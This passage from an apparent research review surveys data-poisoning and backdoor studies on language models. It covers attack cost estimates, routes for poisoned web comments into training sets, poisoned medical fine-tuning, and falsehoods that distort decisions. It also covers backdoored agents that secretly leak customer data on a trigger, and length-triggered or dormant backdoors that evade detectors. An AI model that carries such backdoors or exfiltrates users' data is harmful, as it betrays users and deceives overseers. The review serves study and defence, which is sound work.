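The check can also miss errors. A relation such as "may treat" doesn't specify a dose, so an answer that names the right drug at ten times the right dose would probably pass. PubMed also contains outdated treatments, as TechSpot notes, and a graph built from it can include them. The first step uses GPT-4, so a hospital that runs its own model for privacy would have to send its answers to OpenAI or find a local replacement.

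### Share of the data or number of documents

Developers train newer models on far more text than Alber and colleagues used. The researchers estimated that an attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Both the number of articles and the amount of training text are 20 times those in the vaccine experiment. The estimate assumes that the proportion of poisoned text in the training data determines its effect.

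Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption for a different kind of poison in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using proportionally more clean text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

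The poison in these runs was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. In smaller experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, or made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues did not test false medical claims, and there is reason to expect those to behave differently. A made-up trigger phrase rarely occurs in clean text, so little else in the training data affects how the model responds to it, whereas a false claim about insulin competes with all the true statements about insulin, and a larger training set contains more of those.

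In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a case somewhere between the two. They trained models on text that included short exchanges favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement when it praised the favoured company than when the names were swapped. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens.

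Larger models in this study were also trained on more text, so a smaller share of poison can amount to the same quantity. At a share of 0.01%, the model with 65 million weights was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points compared with a clean control. At a tenth of that share, the model with 709 million weights was trained on about 284,000, and its preference shifted by a similar 11.1 points. Another pair fits this pattern less well, since about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted a model with 150 million weights by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted one with 1.3 billion weights by only 11.2. For brand preferences, quantity seems to matter more than share, though it isn't the only influence. True text may still counteract a medical falsehood more strongly, because a drug's effect is less a matter of opinion than a car's merits.

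Whether the attack's success depends on the number of false articles or on their share of the training data makes little difference to the attacker's budget. Writing the articles costs about $5 in the first case and under $100 in the second, but getting them into a training set is harder than writing them.

### From a web comment to a training set

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one route, comments under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from Common Crawl. When they inserted poisoned comments into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters that the Allen Institute for AI used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

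0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate may be too favourable to the attacker, because they posted nothing on live sites and some sites have bot protections that aren't visible in a stored page. Other developers also filter pages differently. Online advertisements, the other route they examined, failed completely because the pages that Common Crawl stores don't include the advertisement's text.

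Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's answers. A false medical claim in ordinary prose would probably survive rewriting better than the gibberish in the 250-document experiments.

### What instruction tuning removes

The models that Alber and colleagues tested could only continue text. Developers normally put such a model through instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that teaches it to answer questions and follow requests. Graf and colleagues measured their poison's effect before and after instruction tuning on unpoisoned data. The table shows the shift towards the favoured company, in percentage points above a clean control of the same size.

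| Weights | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. At the lowest dose, the model with 1.3 billion weights kept about a fifth. The remaining shifts in the larger models are small and may be partly noise, since each score is based on 20 test pairs for each of the three rivalries. If medical falsehoods fade in the same way, the harmful-answer rate of just over 7% overstates the rate that users of a finished chatbot would see.

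By contrast, Alber and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not significantly reduce harmful answers in a model with four billion weights and 0.1% poison. The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Graf and colleagues planted 40 short exchanges about each pair of companies and compared probabilities, which can reveal small changes. Alber and colleagues planted thousands of long articles and relied on human reviewers, who would notice only a large improvement.

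*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. That study measured how quickly models learn the behaviour during fine-tuning, while Graf and colleagues measured how much of the poisoning remains after clean training, so both results can be true. Neither study shows how much of a planted falsehood a large commercial model would keep, so it would also be risky to assume that very large models lose the effects of poisoning even more easily.

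### Poisoned medical fine-tuning

An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data avoids most of this loss, because little or no training follows. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on real patient notes paired with bad advice that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or called for unnecessary scans. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the notes with normal answers.

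The effects were far larger than in the experiments with planted web text. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning and for 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. Its rate of recommending a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. In Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, that rate rose from 5.5% to 94.5%. The poisoned models needed no trigger, so any patient's notes could produce the bad advice.

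This attack requires a much larger share of the data to be poisoned. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set grew, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Someone who slips a few false records into a hospital's dataset would therefore achieve much less than a supplier who provides the whole dataset.

As in the earlier study, medical benchmarks did little to reveal the poisoning. The GPT-4o model that discouraged vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap, but a hospital without the clean model for comparison would see only a respectable score. The model that recommended unnecessary scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. Asking either model about a few dozen patients who needed a vaccine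 or didn't need a scan would have been a much more sensitive test.

Yang and colleagues also found a possible warning sign in the weights. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 by training an adapter, the adapter's largest weights were bigger if the data contained more poison. Shrinking the large weights reduced the success rate of the X-ray attack from 100% to 72%, but it was less effective against attacks the model had learned more strongly. A hospital could use the size of the weights as a warning only if it knew how large they would be in a clean adapter trained on similar data.

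## From a false answer to a wrong decision

In many products, nobody reads the model's answer. A program questions the model and applies a rule to the reply to sort a referral or pick a supplier. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether asking a model about the altered fact, the usual measure of poisoning, predicts how such decisions turn out. It predicted them poorly in both directions. Models that favoured a false capital city on nearly every direct question seldom led to that city being chosen in a simple game, while some facts that passed the direct test were still accompanied by wrong choices.

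Earlier studies mostly measure the answers a model gives, not the decisions people make from them. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 subjects, such as the fastest animal or the atomic number of gold, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to over 55% when 90% or more were. Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge whole passages for harm, but they did not study decisions based on those passages either.

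### The capital game

Tian and Rizoiu gave each model further training on short sentences about capital cities. For each target country, they added 1,000 false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", to the poisoned copy's training text, and 1,000 true ones in the same places to a clean control's. For the two smallest models, which had eleven target countries, the training text also kept 465 true statements about each country. False sentences made up about 35% of that text, far more than the 1% or less in the experiments with planted web text. The game therefore measures what a falsehood does once a model has learned it, and gives little evidence of how easily an attacker could plant it.

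Neither copy saw the game during training. Each board has eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. Each of seven questions names four of the cards and asks whether the country's capital is among them. The model answers from memory without seeing the board. A fixed rule then picks a card based on the answers, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

To get an answer, the program compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the model's next words. Some models lean towards one of these words whatever the question, so the program also asks about the other four cards and takes the difference:

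p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(Sᶜ)])

Here S is the group of four cards in the question, Sᶜ is the other four, and ℓ is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the answer counts as yes if p is at least one half. A constant bias towards "true" adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels out.

Each card has a pattern of seven answers that would all be correct if that card were the capital. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, and any two of them differ in exactly four places. The rule picks the card whose pattern differs from the model's answers in the fewest places.

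### One board by hand

Suppose the country is France and the poisoned model has learned that its capital is Berlin. In the invented board below, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The last four columns count how many of the model's answers differ from each card's pattern when the model gets the listed questions wrong.

| Card | Pattern | Question 2 wrong | 1 and 2 wrong | 1, 2 and 5 wrong | 1, 2 and 4 wrong |
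|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1010101 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Berlin | 0110011 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Madrid | 1100110 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rome | 0001111 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Lisbon | 1011010 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Vienna | 0111100 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Oslo | 1101001 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Athens | 0000000 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Question 2 asks whether the capital of France is one of Berlin, Madrid, Vienna and Oslo. The correct answer is no, but the falsehood makes the model more likely to answer yes. If this is its only mistake, the model's answers differ from Paris's card in one place and from every other card in at least three, so the rule still picks Paris.

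Question 1 names Paris, Madrid, Lisbon and Oslo. If the model wrongly answers no to this question as well, Paris, Berlin and Vienna tie, each contradicting two of the model's answers. The rule breaks a tie by choosing the card that contradicts the answers the model was least sure of. If the model also answers no to question 5 (Paris, Madrid, Rome, Vienna), Berlin contradicts only one answer and wins.

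Only questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 separate Paris from Berlin. The other three mention both cities or neither, so their correct answers are the same whichever is the capital. Berlin wins only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or if two do and the tie is broken in its favour.

### Results for eight models

The direct test gives the model sentence openings about a country and checks whether it rates the true or the false capital as more probable. The table shows Tian and Rizoiu's averages over five training runs per model, in percent. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

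| Model | False capital, direct test (poisoned) | False capital, game (clean) | False capital, game (poisoned) | True capital, game (clean) | True capital, game (poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
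| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

The poisoned models chose the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their clean controls, and their accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Using the direct result as the model's chance of error in the product formula would greatly overestimate the number of wrong decisions in this game.

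The rule's tolerance for one mistake explains part of the difference, but much of it arises before the rule is applied. When Tian and Rizoiu had the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B choose among all eight capitals by name, it picked the false one 94.5% of the time. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, it took the false side on only 42.4% of boards, against 27% to 29% for clean models. Most of the drop therefore comes from switching from naming a capital to judging whether it belongs to a group. The poisoned sentences resemble the first task much more than the second, which may be why the falsehood affected the two tasks so unevenly.

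Planted falsehoods can carry over much better than this. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 varied documents describing a world in which people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Falsehoods taught this way usually affected such tasks, and the variety of the documents was a main reason. Facts inserted by AlphaEdit, one of the weight-editing methods described earlier, carried over poorly. Blatant falsehoods also carried over less well than plausible ones. The false capital of France in the game is blatant, and the training text repeated it in a handful of sentence forms. An attacker who planted thousands of plausible medical articles might produce the intended decisions much more often than the game's training text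 did.

Clean models also fail to use what they know, so the controls are essential. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight clean models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% when they appeared inside a request. Depending on the model, 19% to 90% of the claims it had corrected when they appeared alone went uncorrected inside a request. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), models that had the relevant knowledge about a cancer case still failed to commit to a decision 3.1% to 9.1% of the time. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that a model moving through a grid maze often held information internally that its moves did not reflect.

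### Errors that land on a third city

In seven of the eight models, accuracy fell by more points than the rate of choosing the false capital rose. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy but chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so about 16 points of the loss came from choosing cities that the false sentences had not linked to the country.

The last column of the worked board shows how this can happen. The model answers questions 1 and 2 in line with the falsehood, then makes an ordinary mistake on question 4 by answering yes to Rome, Lisbon, Vienna and Oslo. Vienna's pattern now differs from the model's answers in one place, while the patterns for Paris and Berlin each differ in three. The rule picks Vienna, although nobody taught the model anything false about Vienna. Even without the ordinary mistake, Vienna could have won the three-way tie.

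The individual answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B fit this account. Poisoning lowered its accuracy from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separate the true capital from the false one, but raised it slightly on the other questions, from 73.1% to 76.2%. In a separate run with 128 false statements per country, Gemma's accuracy fell on both kinds of question, from 86.8% to 73.7% on the first and from 89.3% to 70.2% on the second. The false training seems to have damaged Gemma's general ability to answer questions of this form, not just its knowledge of the capital.

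Someone investigating a tampered product would have a hard time tracing an error like Vienna. A program that searched the product's decisions for Berlin would miss it, and a user's complaint about Vienna would give the support team no reason to suspect a falsehood about Berlin. In a medical product, a false statement about one drug could likewise lead a rule to a second drug that the attacker never had in mind.

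### Facts that pass the direct test

With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest Qwen models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (eleven countries in each of three runs). A tester would pass those 15 facts. Yet facts that had passed were involved in 26 of the 63 boards that changed from the true capital to the false one in the 0.5B model, and in 12 of 18 in the 1.5B model. Clean models that differed only in their random starting conditions disagreed in this way on about 3 boards at the 0.5B size and 1.5 boards at the 1.5B size.

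A fact passes if the model still rates the true capital as more probable than the false one, even slightly. For facts that passed, the 0.5B model rated the true capital about 100 million times as probable as the false one after clean training, averaged per word piece, but only about 1.16 times as probable after poisoning. For facts that failed, the false capital ended up about 1.35 times as probable as the true one. The two groups had moved almost equally far and ended just on either side of equal probability. A different kind of question can then easily change the answer.

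Passing and failing facts also did similar damage in the 0.5B model. Beyond the usual disagreement between clean models, poison moved choices from the true to the false capital on 6.1% of boards for passing facts and 6.6% for failing ones. With so few countries, there could still be a real difference of several points in either direction. A tester has to run the decision itself to learn how a poisoned fact affects it, because the margin doesn't reliably predict the damage. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across settings.

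The wording of a prompt can determine whether a planted falsehood affects the answer. When Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B model for the currency of Chile's capital and requested only the answer, it gave the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote the false capital, Berlin, and then the euro. Across 231 questions of this kind to three poisoned models, the answer fitted the false capital 63 times when the model was told to name the capital first and once when it was asked for the answer alone. Only four questions met all the researchers' conditions for a fair comparison, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. It also suggests that a planted falsehood could matter more in products that have the model write out intermediate steps.

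General benchmarks were even less informative than direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on text that placed the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model favoured the false location on all 12 questions written to test it, but scored only 0.2 points below its clean control on MMLU. Just two of MMLU's 14,042 questions are about the spleen's location, and the poisoned model answered both correctly. It scored 8 points below the original model, but the clean control lost nearly as much from the extra training alone, so the drop was not a sign of poison.

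### Retraining on the true facts

A company that finds a false fact in its model would naturally train the model on the true one. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B after a harsher form of poisoning, in which they replaced every true statement about eleven capitals with a false one. They then trained the poisoned model on the true statements for the same number of steps, and trained a clean control the same way. They ran the experiment three times, each with a different set of eleven capitals.

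After the repair, the poisoned models favoured the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons but picked it in only 10.8% of games, less than the 12.5% expected from random picks among eight cards. The clean controls scored 88.4%. The poisoned models had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% before the repair, so their decisions were far worse afterwards, even though the repair had corrected their answers.

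The repaired models rarely returned to the false capital, choosing it on only 25 of 825 boards, but their answers in the game had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it was not. Even when both capitals were in the same group, so that the falsehood should not have affected the answer, they were right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the clean controls. Tian and Rizoiu do not establish why this happened.

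To separate the effect of the true statements from that of extra training, they gave other copies the same amount of training on text that left out the target countries. They then calculated

Δ = (poisoned, repaired − poisoned, extra training) − (clean, repaired − clean, extra training)

where each term is accuracy in the game. The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points, so the repair cost poisoned models more than clean ones every time. The middle figure is smaller because extra training alone had also hurt the poisoned model badly in that run. Its accuracy there can't have been above about 62%, given the other scores.

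The milder version left the true statements in place and added false ones beside them. After the repair, both poisoned and clean models favoured the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons, and the poisoned models' accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. That drop may be unrelated to the poison, since several of the clean models also did badly after further training. Some traces of the falsehood remained. When told outright to use the false capital, the repaired models that had been poisoned chose it on 125 of 165 boards, and the clean ones chose it on 72. This version is closer to an attack through web text, where an attacker can add false pages but can't remove the true ones.

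Extra training that left out the target countries did not remove the falsehood either. In the milder version, it raised the number of prompts on which the model gave the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. The edited facts described earlier usually weakened under fine-tuning, but those came from a single change to the weights, whereas these models had been trained for three passes on text that stated each falsehood 1,000 times.

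The evidence for the collapse after repair comes from three runs of one small model. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact, but dropped six because the clean models could not play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, some clean controls also fell below the required accuracy after retraining, so the researchers could not attribute the poisoned models' losses to the poison. Still, a company that retrains a poisoned model should repeat both its decision tests and its direct questions. If it has an untampered copy, it can avoid the problem by going back to that copy.

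### A false story that outlasted its number

The false claims about capitals are invented and get only one word wrong. Tian and Rizoiu also used a real case, Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. On January 6, 2020, police in New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action, ranging from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people for bushfire-related offences. Only 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lit cigarette or match. AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) describes how a News Corp headline the next day, and then a tweet by Donald Trump Jr., turned the figure into 183 arson arrests. The main causes of the fires were drought and extreme heat, according to CNN (2020).

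Tian and Rizoiu trained one set of models on posts with the false claim, a second on corrected versions and a third on neutral text, with three runs of each. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. (They name the model as Qwen3.5 in the main text but as Qwen2.5-1.5B in the training details.) Each model then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings, 10 of which did not mention arson.

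The models trained on the false posts stated that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. When asked for a public briefing, the models trained on the false posts made the claim in seven of nine answers. Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a checker searching for "183" would have missed more than half of them. Results varied across the three runs on the false posts, with two, five and eight assertions out of 12 answers, but no control run had more than one.

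A second experiment tested the effects of the number and the wording separately. Training text that used the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 7 of 12 answers even when it gave the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 when it gave 183. Text that gave 183 but described charges over alleged deliberate fires led to none of these assertions, although 5 of 12 answers repeated the number. The models had learned the wrong number and the wrong story separately, so correcting the number in the training text would not have removed the story.

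To see how the number affected decisions, Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. As training on the false posts continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Of the 22 early replies of 183, 15 had become 133, which also exceeds both thresholds.

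The poison accounts for only part of these errors. The models trained on neutral text were wrong in 68 of 96 results and those trained on corrected posts in 48, and by the end no model in any group gave the true figure. A larger model would probably know more about the fires, and the study covers only one family of claims. A system with a fixed threshold also acts on every number it receives, whereas a person might doubt one. The experiments with developers, described later, test whether people do.

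Correct information in the prompt helped more than the posts' poor results might suggest. When the prompt explained the difference between arson charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts claimed an arson arrest, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. In the capital game, stating the true capital in the prompt raised one repaired model's score from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. A product that looks up the facts behind a decision and gives them to the model may avoid some errors that remain after retraining, if nobody has tampered with the documents it consults.

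## Hidden triggers that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning tends to weaken planted facts, as the editing experiments showed, but it can leave a backdoor almost intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on up to 5,000 clean examples and found that the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time.

The models in this study were agents, which are language models that act through other software, for example by looking up an order or clicking a link. The researchers used two public benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles requests from the customers of an online shop (115 test tasks) or an airline (25 test tasks). In WebArena-Lite, it carries out 165 tasks on websites. In both, the attacker wants the agent to send private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appears in a tool's output or on a web page. The agent then continues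 with the task, so the user sees nothing unusual.

### Clean training on a backdoored agent

The researchers first acted as the attacker. For τ-Bench, they fine-tuned a model on records of an agent serving shop customers, after poisoning half of the records. In the poisoned records, the agent responded to the trigger by sending the customer's details away. For WebArena, they poisoned 25% of the training data. The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting developer and trained the backdoored model on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean examples.

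In WebArena, the attack succeeded 100% of the time both before and after the clean training. In τ-Bench, it succeeded in all the shop tasks before the clean training and in more than 90% of the airline tasks after it. The number of normal tasks the agents completed went up during the clean training, so a developer would have seen only an improvement.

The table gives results for a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights. In the last two rows, the developer trained an adapter instead of changing all the weights.

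| Training | Test tasks | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shop | 22.6% | – |
| Clean shop data | Shop | 41.7% | – |
| Shop data with 50% poison | Shop | 39.1% | 100% |
| None | Airline | 10.0% | – |
| Clean shop data | Airline | 18.0% | – |
| Shop data with 50% poison | Airline | 16.7% | 98.1% |
| The same, then 500 clean examples | Airline | 18.7% | 100% |
| The same, then 1,000 clean examples | Airline | 17.3% | 100% |

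Without the trigger, the poisoned models never sent the data. The backdoored model also completed far more shop tasks than the original model, so a company choosing between the two would probably prefer the backdoored one. The improvement came from training on shop tasks, since clean training produced a slightly larger one. The differences between the trained models on airline tasks mean little. For example, the agent completed 14 of 75 runs in one of the last two rows and 13 in the other.

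Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the agent for completing a task. This raised normal performance but did not remove the backdoor. The reward depends only on the outcome, so an agent that leaks a customer's address and then changes the order correctly earns as much as one that only changes the order.

These tests started from heavily poisoned models, and a lighter backdoor may be more fragile. Before any clean training, a model with three billion weights and 5% poison leaked data in 47.0% of shop tasks but only 1.0% of airline tasks. At 50% poison, it leaked in 100% of shop tasks and 54.6% of airline tasks. Moving to a new kind of task can therefore disable much of a backdoor on its own. However, the larger model in the table still leaked in 82.1% of airline tasks at 5% poison.

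### Why clean examples may leave a trigger in place

A simplified model with two weights shows why clean data can have so little effect. Let x₁ equal 1 when the agent is serving a customer, and let x₂ equal 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The probability p that the agent leaks the data is

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. After each training example, the program changes each weight by

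Δwᵢ = −η(p − y)xᵢ

where η is a small step size and y is 0 if the example shows no leak. A clean example without the trigger has x₂ = 0, so it doesn't change w₂ at all.

Suppose the poisoned model has w₁ = −4 and w₂ = 8. Its probability of leaking is 1.8% without the trigger and 98.2% with it. Clean training can only lower w₁, and it does so slowly because p is already close to 0. If w₁ falls to −5, the probability of a leak falls to 0.7% without the trigger but only to 95.3% with it. A clean example that contained the trigger would have a much greater effect, because p would start near 1 and the program would lower both weights.

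*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested clean examples of this second kind against a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a special word or phrase. The researchers trained models to sort news articles by topic but to give one fixed topic whenever an article had a certain length. They also included correctly labelled articles of that length in the training data. With 20 of these articles, the backdoor worked 96.9% of the time, and with 100 it worked 78.1% of the time. A backdoor triggered by any article above a minimum length weakened less, from 98.0% to 94.9%. Because the researchers added the correctly labelled articles during the poisoned training, the results show that such examples weaken a backdoor as it forms, but not how many a developer would need to remove one afterwards.

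The weights that produce a backdoor in a real network also affect the network's other behavior, so ordinary training can damage the backdoor by accident. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning easily erased earlier backdoors in shared image models, which they attribute partly to the trigger's absence from the new data. Because clean examples lack the trigger, they don't train the model to drop the backdoor, but they also don't reinforce it as the surrounding weights change.

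Which effect is stronger probably depends on how firmly the attacker established the backdoor and how far the new training moves the weights. Wang and colleagues made their backdoor more durable by choosing a trigger that gives an image nearly the same internal representation as genuine images of the attacker's target class. If the target class is dogs, a developer's clean pictures of dogs help preserve the backdoor. The attack succeeded almost every time on most of six tasks, even though the developer's fine-tuning changed the whole model.

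A trigger's wording also affects how well it works. In WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues found that at a 5% poisoning rate, a passage of ordinary English worked as a trigger 98.2% of the time, while a random string of similar length worked only 8.4% of the time. Triggers in natural text are therefore easier to plant, but they are also more likely to turn up in a company's own data. There they could set off the backdoor in front of staff, or weaken it if they appear in clean training examples.

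### A backdoor triggered by length

Wen and colleagues also tested whether their backdoor survived a change of task. They trained a model on programming requests and planted a backdoor triggered by inputs of a certain length. The backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so a developer would not have noticed the backdoor from the accuracy score.

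The drop to 40% is much larger than any that further clean training caused in the agent experiments. The trigger may be one reason. The backdoor responded to inputs of about 64 tokens or more, and some of the news articles in the paper's other experiments have more than 90. If the fine-tuning data included articles that long, many clean examples met the trigger condition and taught the model to behave normally. The new task also differed more from the original task, since learning to reply with a single topic label changes a model's behavior more than moving an agent from shop customers to airline passengers does.

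The hypothetical calculation set survival in the product formula at one half. The 40% here is a little lower, and the agent results are close to 100%. A length trigger also affects another factor, the share of queries that contain the trigger, because ordinary conversations grow longer without the attacker's help. In one test, Wen and colleagues had a backdoored model chat over many turns and checked whether it tried to email the conversation to an outsider. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. The hypothetical calculation assumed that 0.1% of queries involved the altered content. If one conversation in ten ran past 700 tokens, that share would be a hundred times larger.

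The email went out only if the product was set up to carry out such requests automatically. A company could stop it by requiring a person to approve each email, although the model could still put the private text in its reply.

### Adaptation that strengthens or exposes a backdoor

So far, fine-tuning has either preserved a backdoor or weakened it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dormant Backdoor* that it can also strengthen one. They built models that behave much like clean ones when a developer downloads them and can pass existing detectors. Ordinary fine-tuning then amplified the backdoor across a range of datasets and fine-tuning methods, and the attacker did not need to know in advance what the developer would use the model for.

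A company that tests a base model only on arrival could therefore approve it and then create the danger itself by adapting it, so it would have to test the adapted copy as well. This also complicates the product formula, which includes adaptation only as a chance for the alteration to disappear, because adapting a model with this kind of backdoor makes it more likely to err.

Adaptation can also reveal the tampering. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, planted backdoors in four older language models and then adapted them to tasks the attacker had not planned for. In one case, they trained BERT, a Google model from 2018, to label a film review as negative whenever it contained a certain politician's name. They then adapted the model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, villages and films. The model put 6.09% of entries in the category "Animal"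 without the name, but 99.88% when the name replaced the first word of each entry.

The researchers measured such shifts with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the share of entries the model puts in category x with the trigger present, and Q(x) is the share without it. The result is 0 if the trigger changes nothing. Here the "Animal" category alone contributes 0.9988 × ln(0.9988 / 0.0609), or about 2.79, which is almost the whole total.

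A news site that used this model to sort its articles would soon notice that stories about a politician kept being filed under animals. If the trigger were rare, the site might never notice. The effect was also easy to see in the main experiments because the researchers kept the backdoored model's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so the new training could not weaken the backdoor. These errors help reveal the backdoor, but they also harm users, since a backdoor designed for film reviews can corrupt products unrelated to films.

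An attacker can also suppress the odd predictions. Zhang and colleagues did this by training the model on several other tasks at the same time, using examples that contained the trigger but kept the correct answer. On ten new tasks, the divergence was mostly above 0.5 without this extra training and mostly below 0.1 with it, and the original backdoor still worked at least 99.5% of the time. *Backdoor Complications* (2026), a later study from the German research centre CISPA, reports the same pattern across three models and 15 datasets, including an attack that suppresses the side effects on tasks it was not trained on. Strange predictions are worth investigating, but their absence is weak evidence that a model is clean.

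### Traits passed on through imitation

A model can also inherit tampering from another model without receiving any of its weights. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it is a cheap way to give a small model some of a larger one's abilities. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits.

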